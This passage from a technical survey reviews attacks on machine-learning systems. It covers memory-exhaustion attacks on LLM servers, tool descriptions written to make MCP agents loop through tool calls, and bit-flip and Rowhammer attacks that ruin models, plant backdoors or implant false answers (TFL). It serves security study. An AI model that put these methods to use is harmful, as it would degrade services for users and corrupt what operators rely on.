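This is about 6 milliseconds for a prefill of 100 milliseconds and 16 places, however long the attacker's answer becomes. They tested this on an Nvidia L40S card with 48 gigabytes of memory, running Qwen3-8B in vLLM, a widely used serving program. When LoopLLM prompts made up 50–75% of requests, ordinary users waited only 3–5.7% longer for their first token. Each further token took about 7% longer because the card reads the whole KV cache at every step, and the attacker's long answers had enlarged it.

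The wait becomes much longer once the cache is full. vLLM admits requests in order of arrival. If the first request in the queue needs more memory than is free, all the requests behind it have to wait, even those that would fit. If the running requests need more memory than there is, the server evicts one of them, discards its cache and later recomputes it from the prompt and the tokens generated so far.

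Wang, Fan and colleagues designed an attack called Fill and Squeeze that causes both situations. The attacker first fills the cache with requests for long answers, then sends smaller requests that repeatedly push it past capacity. The attacker estimates how full the cache is from the pauses between tokens in the answers they receive, which lengthen as the cache fills.

In the main test, ordinary users sent short instructions at random intervals to one L40S card, and the researchers averaged the results over five runs. The table shows ordinary users' average time to the first token in seconds. ExtendAttack is an older method that writes some characters of a question as number codes, so that the model spends many tokens decoding them.

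| Model | No attack | Engorgio | LoopLLM | ExtendAttack | Fill and Squeeze, plain prompts | Fill and Squeeze, ExtendAttack prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.80 | 0.85 | 11.05 | 35.95 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 3.46 | 10.55 | 97.83 | 104.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.07 | 13.29 | 5.31 | 16.08 |

The attacker's tokens cost less than a dollar per run for Fill and Squeeze, at the prices that Wang, Fan and colleagues assume.

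The paper's introduction gives an average slowdown of 20–280 times for the first token compared with existing attacks, and the survey repeats this range. The abstract gives 75–742 times compared with no attack, which matches the plain-prompt results for the first two models. The introduction's range is hard to reproduce from the table. A cleaner comparison uses ExtendAttack prompts in both cases and changes only when the attacker sends them. In that comparison, timing lengthened the wait by a factor of 42 on Qwen3-8B, 10 on Gemma3-12B and only 1.2 on the DeepSeek model.

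The table also weakens the claim that long outputs alone do little harm. ExtendAttack takes no account of the server's memory, yet it raised the wait on the DeepSeek model from 0.08 to 13.29 seconds, more than Fill and Squeeze did with plain prompts. LoopLLM lengthened the wait twelvefold on Qwen3-8B, where it had seemed almost harmless in the first test. Both attacks caused evictions in the main test, so they had evidently filled the cache, though neither was designed to. Long answers do little harm to other users while the server has spare memory, but they also use up that memory.

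The serving program affects how easily this happens. SGLang, an alternative to vLLM, reserves space for up to 4,096 future tokens per request, so a few requests can reserve all the available memory before it is actually full. In tests on Gemma3-12B with SGLang, ordinary users waited 267 seconds for the first token under LoopLLM and 212 seconds under Fill and Squeeze. Even Engorgio, which had no effect on that model in vLLM, made them wait 201 seconds.

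Memory was also the weak point when Li and colleagues tested ThinkTrap on their own server. They ran an 8-billion-parameter model on four RTX 2080 Ti cards, consumer hardware from 2018, with an output limit of 32,768 tokens. At ten attack prompts per minute, the server ran out of memory after about 80 prompts, and many requests failed. The server used Transformers, a general toolkit for running models, so the result probably overstates what so few requests could do to a large commercial service.

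Fill and Squeeze also has clear limits. When eight cards shared the work of one model, the same attack was too weak to fill the cache. It also failed on Llama-3.1-8B, which had a maximum context of 8,192 tokens in the test and tended to end its answers early. Ordinary users waited 127 milliseconds for the first token, slightly less than without an attack.

For ethical reasons, Wang, Fan and colleagues did not attack a commercial service, but they observed a production system with a much larger model to see whether they could still infer from the pauses between tokens how full the cache was. Their program identified the correct one of several usage ranges 77% of the time, compared with 87% in the laboratory. When the system spread requests over two copies of the model, accuracy fell to 68%. An attacker has to train such a program on similar hardware first. The test doesn't show whether the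 attack itself would succeed on the production system.

### Agents that call tools

An output limit usually applies to a single reply, but an agent, a system in which a language model uses tools to complete a task, may produce many replies for one request. After each call to a tool, such as a search engine or a calendar, the model uses the result to generate another reply, which may call another tool. With a limit of 4,000 tokens per reply, 20 replies can add up to 80,000 tokens without any of them exceeding the limit.

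The attack in *Beyond Max Tokens* exploits this through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The attacker offers a tool and edits only the text that describes the tool and how to use it. An automated search finds wording that leads the agent to call tools repeatedly before it finishes the task. Gu and colleagues report that these chains of tool calls exceeded 60,000 tokens on the six models tested. The cost per request rose by up to 658 times and energy use by 100 to 560 times, while the agents still completed their tasks.

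The cost can grow faster than the number of tokens written, because the model normally needs the whole conversation again for each new reply. Suppose an agent writes 30 replies of 2,000 tokens each, and ignore the tool results. It writes 60,000 tokens, but the earlier replies that it has to take into account add up to

2,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 29) = 870,000 tokens

A server that keeps the KV cache between replies avoids most of the recomputation, but the cache then occupies memory until the task ends. In the *Beyond Max Tokens* tests, the attack raised the share of the cache in use to 35–74%, so a few such tasks at once could leave other users waiting for memory.

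## Single bit flips in floating-point networks: the Terminal Brain Damage study

Hardware-fault attacks change a network's weights rather than its inputs. In 2019, Hong and colleagues examined 19 image classifiers and found that in all but one, roughly 40–50% of the parameters contain a bit whose flip alone reduces accuracy by more than a tenth. Until then, researchers had good reasons to expect little harm from a few changed weights.

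### Why networks seemed robust

The study's title alludes to *Optimal Brain Damage*, a 1990 paper by Yann LeCun and colleagues. Hong (2020) notes in *Achilles Bits in Deep Neural Networks* that LeCun's method could remove 60% of a network's parameters without harming its performance, and that later pruning methods removed up to 90%. Networks also tolerate a little random noise in their weights. In one experiment, thousands of random bit flips lowered accuracy by only 7% on average.

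As Hong points out, these results describe the best case or the average case. Pruning removes the parameters that matter least, and tests with random errors average over many flips. Neither shows how much damage the worst single flip could do.

The way a test stores the weights also matters. Qin, Sun and Vucinic (2017), in *Robustness of Neural Networks against Storage Media Errors*, ran the random-error test that Hong and colleagues cite. They stored each weight as a 16-bit whole number marking a position between the network's smallest and largest weight, so no flip could push a weight outside that range. One of their networks, with about 2.8 million weights, kept 95% of its accuracy up to an error rate of 2 in 100,000 bits, or about 900 flips. (Hong and colleagues give a figure of 2,600 damaged parameters. It may come from a version with a check bit, which made it possible to detect most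 damaged weights and set them to zero.)

Qin and colleagues avoided floating-point storage because one bit flip can change a 16-bit float from 0.33 to 21,840. They warned that a weight that large would destroy what the network had learned. Researchers therefore already knew of the danger in principle when Hong and colleagues measured how many weights have such a bit and how easily an attacker could flip one.

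### One flip, worked through

The weight 0.15625 from the earlier example equals 1.25 × 2^−3, so its exponent field holds 124 (01111100 in binary). Flipping the top bit of that field adds 128, so the field holds 252 and the weight becomes 1.25 × 2^125. The table shows what other flips do to the same weight.

| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.156250015 |
| 16th mantissa bit from the bottom | 0.156738 |
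| Highest mantissa bit | 0.21875 |
| Sign bit | −0.15625 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.3125 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 8.5 × 10^−21 |
| Highest exponent bit | 5.3 × 10^37 |

(The paper prints the second value as 0.15625828, apparently a slip.)

Suppose this weight connects a neuron with an activation of 0.5 to a neuron in the next layer, and an attacker flips the weight's highest exponent bit.

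1. The product of weight and activation becomes 2.7 × 10^37 instead of 0.08. Everything else the second neuron adds up is negligible by comparison.
2. The sum is positive, so it passes through ReLU unchanged.
3. Each neuron in the following layer multiplies it by its own weight. A weight of 0.1 gives 2.7 × 10^36, and a weight of −0.1 gives a negative number, which ReLU turns into zero.
4. The class scores at the end depend almost entirely on this one value, so the class that it favours most gets the highest score.

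The network then gives much the same answer for every picture except those for which the first neuron's activation is zero. Zero times a huge weight is still zero, so the flip doesn't change the answer for those pictures.

In a deep network, the value may also grow too large for the format. The largest 32-bit float is about 3.4 × 10^38, and anything above it becomes infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN ("not a number"), and any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN. *V-ABFT* (2026), which proposes a way to detect hardware errors, describes such values spreading through an entire model.

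### The search and its results

Hong and colleagues tested eight networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), six on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet. For the MNIST networks, they flipped every bit of every parameter, one at a time, and measured the accuracy on all 10,000 test images. For the smallest network, which has 21,840 parameters, this took about 700,000 flips and 7 billion predictions. The same search on VGG-16 for ImageNet would have taken 942 days on their computers.

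They therefore ran reduced tests on the larger networks. On CIFAR-10 they flipped only exponent bits and used a tenth of the test images. On ImageNet they flipped only the highest exponent bit, in 20,000 randomly chosen parameters per network, and averaged over five such samples. A sample of that size estimates the share of vulnerable parameters to within about one percentage point. Leaving out the other bits can only lower this estimate.

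The table shows the share of vulnerable parameters (a RAD above 0.1 from one flip) for 11 of the 19 networks.

| Images | Network | Parameters | Vulnerable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Basic network | 21,840 | 50.2% |
| MNIST | Basic network, layers twice as wide | 85,670 | 50.0% |
| MNIST | Basic network with PReLU | 21,843 | 99.2% |
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 61,706 | 46.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 2.5 million | 47.3% |
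| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 14.7 million | 46.2% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 61.1 million | 47.3% |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 138.4 million | 42.1% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 47.8% |
| ImageNet | DenseNet-161 | 28.9 million | 49.0% |
| ImageNet | Inception-v3 | 27.2 million | 40.8% |

Doubling the width of the layers left the share of vulnerable parameters unchanged, so larger networks were no safer and had more dangerous bits. Inception-v3 looks slightly safer than the others mainly because it contains extra classifiers used only during training. Without them, 46.5% of its parameters are vulnerable.

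Hong chose the threshold of 0.1 because earlier attacks, such as corrupting the training data, had struggled to do that much damage. Many of the flips do far more damage. In LeNet-5, 40% of the parameters can cause a RAD above 0.5. In ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and Inception-v3, the share of vulnerable parameters is almost the same at a threshold of 0.8 as at 0.1.

All 19 networks have at least one parameter in which a single bit flip can remove more than 90% of the network's accuracy. This drop is larger than expected for the CIFAR-10 networks, because random guessing among ten classes gives a RAD below 0.9. Perhaps the worst flips produce NaN scores, which the test might count as wrong for every class.

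### Why the top exponent bit

In the five networks where Hong and colleagues compared flip directions, every damaging flip they counted changed a 0 to a 1. The CIFAR-10 version of AlexNet has 1,185,957 vulnerable parameters and 1,185,964 damaging flips, so nearly every vulnerable parameter has exactly one dangerous bit. That bit is almost always the highest exponent bit.

The reason is that trained weights are small. For any weight between −2 and 2, the exponent field holds at most 127, or 01111111 in binary, so its top bit is 0. Flipping any of the other seven bits keeps the field at 127 or less and the weight between −2 and 2, so only flipping the top bit can take the weight outside that range. If such a weight has a magnitude of at least 1, its field holds exactly 127, and flipping the top bit turns it into infinity or NaN.

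A flip from 1 to 0 in the exponent moves the weight towards zero. At worst, this is like pruning one connection, which does little harm to a network. Flipping the sign bit changes a typical weight by at most 2, which also did no severe damage in these tests.

A harsher test supports the claim that low mantissa bits are harmless. In *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models, including language models and image generators, by flipping the same bit position in every number in the targeted part of each network. They mostly corrupted intermediate results rather than stored weights. For 32-bit floats, flipping any one of the lowest 15 mantissa bits in every number reduced quality by less than 1%. The upper mantissa bits did matter when flipped in every number, although a single flip there does little.

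### Positive weights, negative weights and PReLU

About half of a network's weights are negative, and ReLU protects most of those. Activations after ReLU are never negative, so multiplying one by a huge negative weight gives either zero or a huge negative number. ReLU turns that negative number into zero, so the huge value doesn't reach later layers. ReLU lets the large values produced by a huge positive weight through, which is why the share of vulnerable weights is close to 50%.

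In LeNet-5, the first and last layers are exceptions because negative weights are vulnerable there too. Hong and colleagues suggest that a flip in the first layer acts like a corruption of the input image. The last layer has no ReLU and uses softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities, so a hugely negative score rules out one class for nearly every image. With ten classes, the network loses about a tenth of its correct answers from this alone, which is right at the threshold.

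PReLU, a variant of ReLU that can make training more effective, removes this protection. It multiplies negative values by a small learned number instead of setting them to zero:

PReLU(x) = x if x > 0, and a × x otherwise

With a = 0.25, the value −2.7 × 10^37 becomes −6.8 × 10^36, which still overwhelms the other inputs to the next layer. When Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU with PReLU in the basic MNIST network, the share of vulnerable parameters rose from 50.2% to 99.2%.

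Neither batch normalisation nor dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, lowered the share of vulnerable parameters by more than 6.3 percentage points. The researchers had expected both to help because they tend to keep weights small. But small weights give little protection, because a single bit flip can multiply a weight by 2^128, which turns even 0.001 into a number with 36 digits.

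### The simulated Rowhammer attacks

Hong and colleagues tested whether an attacker could flip such a bit in practice by simulating Rowhammer with a database of bit flips other researchers had recorded in 12 memory setups. The most vulnerable setup has 21,538 places where a bit can flip from 0 to 1, and the least vulnerable has 1,365. The team had first tried the attack steps on a physical machine, but decided that results from their own memory chips would be hard to generalise.

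The surgical attacker looks for a memory cell that flips from 0 to 1, then tries to get a vulnerable weight stored so that its top exponent bit falls in that cell. Operating systems allocate memory in 4-kilobyte pages, each of which holds 1,024 weights. The ImageNet networks have so many vulnerable weights that a suitable one exists for each of the 1,024 positions. The search for a cell therefore took equally long for all five networks. The attacker had to test 4 rows of memory in the best setup, 64 in the median case and 4,679 in the worst. At the assumed 200 milliseconds per row, that is less than a second, 13 seconds and 16 minutes.

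The simulation measured only this search. The attacker still has to get the victim's weights onto the right page, and the paper's 100% success rate for surgical attackers assumes that they can. One way relies on deduplication, in which a host computer saves memory by keeping a single copy of identical pages that belong to different customers. An attacker who loads the same weights as the victim may then share a page with the victim. This requires a host that uses deduplication and an attacker who knows at least some of the weights.

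The second condition is often easy to meet, because many companies build their models on public ones. Hong and colleagues kept the first ten layers of a public VGG-16 or ResNet-50 and trained a new final layer to recognise traffic signs or flowers. All the vulnerable parameters they found in those ten layers of the public model were also vulnerable in the new model. An attacker could therefore study a public model to prepare an attack on a private model built on it.

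The blind attacker can't choose where flips land. For VGG-16, 42.1% of the parameters have a dangerous top exponent bit, and each parameter has 32 bits, so a random flip in the weights does serious damage with a probability of about

42.1% ÷ 32 = 1.3%

The chance that at least one of n such flips succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.013)^n, which reaches one half at roughly 50 flips. An attacker who can cause enough flips therefore doesn't need to choose which bits to flip.

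To test this, the researchers simulated 25 runs on each of the 12 memory setups, with up to 300 hammering attempts per run. The target was a program that continuously classified pictures with VGG-16. On average, 15.6 of the 25 runs pushed the RAD above 0.1. In the most vulnerable setup 24 runs succeeded, and in the least vulnerable only one did, although in that run a single flip destroyed 99.9% of the accuracy. Only 6 of the 300 runs crashed the program, probably because the weights take up most of its memory and random flips rarely hit anything else that matters. (Hong's later account counts 7,500 attempts and gives a crash rate of 0.08%. Per run, the rate is 2%.)

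The success rates come from simulations that favour the attacker, because bits could flip only in the memory of the victim's program, including its code. Hong and colleagues argue that even an attacker with limited knowledge of how the system assigns memory can largely confine flips to that program. On a real machine, some flips would probably hit other programs or the operating system, and the attack would then take longer or cause more crashes.

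### Capping the activations

Hong and colleagues tested two changes to the networks. One replaces ReLU with ReLU6, which caps activations at 6. The value 2.7 × 10^37 then becomes 6, which is still wrong but no longer overwhelms the other activations.

A small MNIST network trained with ReLU6 from the start had 1.4% vulnerable parameters instead of 50.2%, with no loss of accuracy. Retraining a large network takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also substituted ReLU6 into ImageNet networks that were already trained. The table includes a milder version that caps each layer's activations at the largest value ordinary pictures produce there.

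| Network | Limit on activations | Accuracy | Vulnerable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | None | 56.5% | 47.3% |
| AlexNet | 6 | 39.8% | 2.8% |
| AlexNet | Separate for each layer | 56.5% | 5.3% |
| VGG-16 | None | 64.3% | 41.1% |
| VGG-16 | 6 | 38.6% | 11.7% |
| VGG-16 | Separate for each layer | 64.3% | 12.1% |

A limit of 6 lowers accuracy by 17 percentage points on AlexNet and 26 on VGG-16, because these networks normally produce larger activations. The separate limits do not seem to lower accuracy, but the test could hardly have shown a loss, because the researchers set the limits so that no normal activation on the validation images exceeds them. New images might occasionally produce activations above the limits.

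Neither version protects the last layer, which uses softmax instead of ReLU. In AlexNet, that layer holds about 7% of the parameters. If half of them are positive and vulnerable, they alone account for the 2.8% of parameters that remain vulnerable. In VGG-16, the last layer holds only 3%, so most of the remaining vulnerable weights must be in earlier layers. Even at 2.8%, AlexNet still has 1.7 million vulnerable parameters. A blind attacker would need many more flips, but a surgical attacker needs only one of these parameters.

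### Storing weights as 8-bit integers

The other change is to use integer weights, which have no exponent. Hong and colleagues converted LeNet-5 to 8-bit weights and flipped each bit individually. They found no vulnerable parameters, compared with 49% before, and accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 99.0%. In a version that reduced most weights to −1 or 1, they found that 1% of the parameters were vulnerable, mostly in the first and last layers.

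LeNet-5 has only about 62,000 parameters and solves an easy task, so the result is weak evidence about large models. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes a counterexample, an 8-bit version of the language model OPT-125M. The researchers flipped bits at random, at a rate of 3 in 10,000, and the model occasionally collapsed. They then replayed the flips from some of the trials in which it collapsed, one at a time, and some of these flips caused a collapse on their own.

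### Other formats and other kinds of damage

Language models commonly use 16-bit floats, which come in two main formats. In *float16*, the exponent has 5 bits, so flipping the top one multiplies a small weight by 2^16, or 65,536. In *bfloat16*, the exponent has 8 bits, as in a 32-bit float, so the factor is 2^128. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) gives a general rule that the largest possible error grows exponentially with the number of bits in an integer, but doubly exponentially with the number of exponent bits in a float.

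Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected faults into three language models and found that certain exponent bits caused most of the damage in float16. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) reports that a single well-chosen exponent flip reduced the accuracy of three reasoning models to 0%.

Accuracy over a whole test set can miss harm to particular inputs. Hong and colleagues also looked for bit flips that make a network misclassify one chosen picture while the network's RAD stays below 0.05. Such bits are rarer but not hard to find. In the basic MNIST network, flipping any one of 141 bits could make the network classify a certain 4 as a 6, and in the CIFAR-10 version of AlexNet, thousands of bits worked for some pairs of classes. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (2025) claims that one flip can plant a backdoor, which makes a network misbehave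 only when an input contains a secret trigger.

The exhaustive search also covered only parameters. In *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that bit flips in the program code of compiled networks can do damage too.

Testing bits one at a time also can't find combinations of flips that are harmful together but do little alone. Rakin, He and Fan (2019) searched for such combinations in quantised networks in *Bit-flip attack*, and Yao, Rakin and Fan carried out this kind of attack on real memory chips in *DeepHammer*.

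## Searching for the few bits that matter, from image classifiers to language models

Storing weights as 8-bit integers removes the exponent bit that makes single flips destructive in floating-point networks, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who calculates which bits to flip. About a dozen chosen flips reduce an 8-bit image classifier's accuracy to that of random guessing, and researchers have since found single flips that ruin language models with billions of weights.

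### What one flip does to an 8-bit weight

Computers usually store signed integers in two's complement, a format in which the top bit counts negatively. An 8-bit integer with the bits b₇ to b₀ has the value

−128 × b₇ + 64 × b₆ + 32 × b₅ + … + 2 × b₁ + b₀

The integer 5 is 00000101, or 4 + 1. Flipping its top bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 4 + 1 = −123.

The weight is this integer times the scale factor. Rakin and colleagues set the scale factor of each layer so that the largest weight becomes 127. If the largest weight is 0.635, the scale factor is 0.005, and the flip changes a small weight of 0.025 to −0.615, which has the opposite sign and is almost as large in magnitude as the largest weight in the layer.

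Even this largest possible shift often makes little difference to a sum over hundreds of inputs. But an attacker can choose a connection whose input is unusually large, or combine several errors that reinforce one another in later layers.

### Ranking bits by their gradient

Rakin, He and Fan's Bit-Flip Attack searches for such errors. The attacker needs the network's weights and a small batch of ordinary images (256 for ImageNet), but not the training data or the correct labels. The attacker tries to raise the loss, which measures how far the network's answers to these images have moved from its original answers, with as few flips as possible.

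The gradient of a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight grows. Changing a bit from 0 to 1 changes the weight by the scale factor times the bit's place value, so

gradient of a bit = gradient of the weight × scale factor × place value

Suppose the weight in the example has a gradient of −2, so the loss rises when the weight falls. The top bit then has a gradient of −2 × 0.005 × (−128) = 1.28. It is 0, and flipping it to 1 should raise the loss by about 1.28. The lowest bit has a gradient of −2 × 0.005 × 1 = −0.01. It is 1, and flipping it to 0 should raise the loss by only 0.01.

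The search then runs in rounds:

1. The attacker runs the images through the network and calculates the gradient of every bit.
2. In each layer, the attacker flips the bit with the largest gradient, measures the loss, and flips the bit back.
3. The attacker compares the layers and permanently flips the bit that raised the loss most.
4. The attacker returns to step 1 with the damaged network, until accuracy is low enough.

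The attacker has to measure the loss in step 2 because a gradient is reliable only for small changes, and flipping a top bit is a large change. ResNet-18 has about 20 layers with weights, so each round takes about 20 measurements, compared with 93 million if the attacker tried every bit.

### A few chosen flips against many random ones

The table shows how many bit flips reduced each of four ImageNet classifiers with 8-bit weights to an accuracy below 0.2%. Random guessing gives 0.1%. Each count is the median of five trials with different batches of images.

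| Network | Bits that store weights | Accuracy before | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 489 million | 56.1% | 17 |
| ResNet-18 | 94 million | 69.5% | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 174 million | 73.1% | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 204 million | 75.8% | 11 |

By contrast, flipping 100 random bits in the 8-bit ResNet-18 lowered its accuracy by only about 0.6 percentage points. (The abstract gives a starting accuracy of 69.8%, which belongs to the floating-point version.)

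One bit in eight is a top bit, so 100 random flips hit about 12 top bits, almost as many bits as the attack flips in total. The attack must therefore also find the right combination of weights, not just flip top bits.

Larger networks didn't consistently need more or fewer bit flips. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 needed slightly fewer than ResNet-18, but on CIFAR-10 the median rose from 10 for a 20-layer ResNet to 18 for a 56-layer one. Storing the weights with 4 or 6 bits instead of 8 made no consistent difference either. The attack also worked with a batch of only 16 images.

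Rakin and colleagues suggest that errors grow as they pass through the layers. They tested this on VGG-16 with CIFAR-10 by restricting the attack to one layer. Flipping 20 bits in the first layer reduced accuracy to 10%, the level of random guessing, while flipping 20 in the last layer left it at 85%. They caution that this explanation may be too simple for other networks. In ResNets, which have connections that skip layers, the attack chose bits spread fairly evenly across the network.

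### Outliers in language models

A language model with 8 billion 8-bit weights has 64 billion bits, almost 700 times as many as ResNet-18. Some weights in these models still have an outsized influence, because they multiply activations that are far larger than the rest.

If a flip changes a weight by Δw, the layer's output changes by

activation × Δw

*Rotated Robustness* gives an example from one layer of OPT-125M, a small language model. A channel is one position in the layer's list of activations. Most activations near channel 706 lie between −0.2 and 0.2, but channel 706 itself reaches about 6. If a top-bit flip changes a weight by 0.64, the output shifts by about 0.13 when the activation is 0.2 and by 3.84, or 30 times as much, when it is 6.

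These outliers appear in the same channels across different texts, so flipping a bit in a weight on one of those channels can disrupt most of the model's output on any subject.

The outliers also explain how a language model can survive a huge number of random flips and still fail because of one. In the study's random-flip test on an 8-bit OPT-125M, each of the 500 trials flipped roughly 200,000 bits. The test measured perplexity, or how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity stayed at or below 100 in 474 trials and exceeded 100 in the other 26, reaching 6,442 in the worst. The researchers traced the flips that caused representative collapses to weights connected to channel 706.

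### Three searches

Attackers can apply Rakin, He and Fan's method to language models, but calculating gradients takes a lot of memory. *Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model needs about 68 gigabytes for this. More recent attacks change how weights are ranked, which matters more when there are so many to choose from.

Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues introduced AttentionBreaker in 2024. The attack first picks out a small set of critical weights. *SilentStriker* (2025) says it ranks weights by a score that combines several measures of sensitivity. An evolutionary algorithm called GenBFA then chooses which bits to flip by recombining and mutating sets of flips, much like the search for sponge examples. *Rotated Robustness* reports, citing AttentionBreaker, that an 8-bit Llama-3-8B failed catastrophically after three flips.

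*SBFA* ranks weights by

|gradient of the weight| × largest change that a permitted flip can make

If a weight has a gradient of 0.5 and a bit flip can change its value by 0.02, it scores 0.01. A weight with a gradient of only 0.1 ranks higher if a flip can change its value by 0.4, because it scores 0.04.

SBFA can do its damage with a single bit flip, even though it permits only flips that keep the new weight between the smallest and largest weights in its layer. In floating-point models, this limit rules out the most extreme exponent flips, which can turn a weight into infinity and crash the program.

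Calculating this score for every weight of Qwen3-8B could take months. SBFA avoids most of the work by going through each layer from the largest gradient to the smallest. The largest change possible in a layer sets a ceiling on the score for any given gradient. Once that ceiling falls below the lowest score on the list of best candidates, the search can skip the rest of the layer.

*TFL*, by the same group, also uses this search, which took about two and a half minutes to find the 100 best candidates in Qwen3-8B on a server with two A100 cards. TFL aims to change the answers to chosen questions, and the score reduced the number of bit flips needed on three models from 8, 20 and 41 with a search by gradient alone to 4, 7 and 13.

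Invisible Hands does without gradients. The attacker runs public text through a public model with the same architecture as the victim and looks for the layer that changes the spread of the activations most. In Llama-2-7B this is the second layer. Within that layer, the score of a weight is

|weight| × size of the activations it multiplies

The attacker then flips the top bit of each of the best candidates in turn, checks the accuracy on a public set of school science questions, and keeps a flip that lowers it enough. The first factor in the score is hard to justify for top-bit flips, because they shift every integer weight by 128 steps regardless of its size. The score's ability to find damaging flips probably comes mostly from the activations.

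The table compares results for the three searches. DROP tests reading comprehension, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge. MMLU is a multiple-choice test with four options, so guessing gives 25%. The figures for AttentionBreaker and SBFA come from *TFL*, which gives no scores for the undamaged models.

| Search | Model | Weight format | Flips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
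| AttentionBreaker | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 8-bit integer, 4-bit float | 50 | 0% on DROP, GSM8K and TriviaQA |
| SBFA | Llama-3.1-8B | 8-bit integer, bfloat16 | 1 | 0% on all three |
| SBFA | Qwen3-8B | 8-bit integer | 1 | DROP 1%, GSM8K 0%, TriviaQA 29% |
| SBFA | Qwen3-8B | bfloat16 | 1 | DROP 0%, GSM8K 2%, TriviaQA 0% |
| SBFA | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | bfloat16 | 2 | 0% on all three |
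| Invisible Hands | Llama-2-7B | 4-bit | 1 | MMLU from 39.5% to 23.5%, perplexity from 14 to 665 |
| Invisible Hands | DeepSeek-7B | 4-bit | 3 | MMLU from 41.4% to 24.7%, perplexity from 17 to 236,807 |
| Invisible Hands | Llama-2-13B | 4-bit | 12 | MMLU from 50.1% to 23.7%, perplexity from 11 to 4,074 |
| Invisible Hands | Mistral-7B | 4-bit | 24 | MMLU from 56.9% to 22.9%, perplexity from 14 to 139 |

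On 8-bit models, Invisible Hands needed between 1 and 16 flips.

The number of flips is a poor basis for ranking the three attacks. The comparison fixed AttentionBreaker's budget at 50 flips in advance, and the attack may need far fewer. The tests also differ, because a ruined model scores zero on open questions but still guesses a quarter of the multiple-choice answers correctly.

The claim that one flip suffices also needs qualification. *TFL* states that one flip brings all of the 8-bit Qwen3-8B's scores to nearly 0%, but its table shows 29% on TriviaQA. The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model needed two flips.

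Invisible Hands nominally makes the weakest assumptions about the attacker. Its title describes an attack "Without Knowledge of Gradients, Data, and Weights", but the score uses the weights of the public copy. The attacker doesn't know the victim's own weights, which may differ after fine-tuning. Almalky and colleagues expect the same positions to remain vulnerable. As support, they show that the attack picks largely the same weights with each of four public data sets, so the choice of text matters little. They don't describe a test on a victim whose weights differ from the public copy. Their expectation is plausible for light fine-tuning, which changes most weights only slightly, but much less so for a model with the same architecture trained from scratch.

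The memory saving is also smaller than the factor of 8 to 10 listed in one of the paper's tables. In the paper's later comparison, memory use falls only by half, from 68 gigabytes to 34.

### Damage that is harder to notice

An operator who notices a model producing gibberish can reload the weights. *SilentStriker* criticises AttentionBreaker for causing such obvious failures, and looks for bit flips that make answers wrong but keep the language fluent. In *TFL*'s comparison, 50 of these flips left the 8-bit Qwen3-8B scoring 3% on DROP and 9% on each of the other two tests. Other attacks have narrower aims, such as removing a model's refusals, planting a backdoor or changing the answers to chosen questions.

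*Rotated Robustness* describes the one-flip backdoor from *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (USENIX Security 2025) as stealthy. An invented example shows how one flip can leave most ordinary answers unchanged. In a floating-point image classifier, flipping a middle exponent bit can change a weight in the last layer from 0.075 to 1.2. If ordinary pictures give the neuron behind this weight an activation of about 0.5, the flip raises the score of one class by about 0.56, which seldom changes the answer. If the attacker designs a pattern that raises the activation to 10, the neuron adds 12 to the score instead of the 0.75 it would have added without the flip, and that class wins.

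TFL needs no special pattern in the input. It changes a language model's answers to two questions, about the first president of the United States and the highest mountain in the world. After the attack, Qwen3-8B names William Henry Harrison, the ninth president, as the first, and Mount Chimborazo as the highest mountain. In each round, the search uses SBFA's score to find 100 candidate flips, then picks the one that best balances making the false answers more likely with preserving performance on unrelated material, such as MMLU questions.

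The attack took 3 or 4 bit flips in Qwen3-8B, 7 in the DeepSeek model and 13 or 14 in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the weight format. The formats are uncertain, since the same Qwen3-8B scores appear under 8-bit integers in one table and under bfloat16 in another. All these flips are in the last layer, which turns the model's final activations into a score for each possible next token. When the search covered every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, it needed only 4 flips, but the model then scored 0% on GSM8K.

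The attack needs more bit flips when the model assigns the false answer a lower probability beforehand. On Qwen3-8B, "William Henry Harrison" took one flip, while the unrelated name "Sakiko" took eight. Before the attack, the loss was 7.5 for Harrison and 15.4 for Sakiko, which correspond to average probabilities per token of about 1 in 1,800 and 1 in 5 million. Planting unrelated answers to both questions took 32 flips and lowered the GSM8K score to 60%, compared with 81% after planting the two plausible answers.

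The damage to other answers is hard to judge without scores for the undamaged models, but it was probably not small. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the three 8-bit models scored 36%, 48% and 52% after TFL. They scored 61%, 68% and 71% after 50 flips by a different attack in the same comparison. The undamaged models presumably score at least that much, so TFL seems to have lowered their scores by around 20 percentage points or more. SBFA does far more damage, but an operator who regularly tests the model would notice a drop of this size.

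### Agents that recommend and buy

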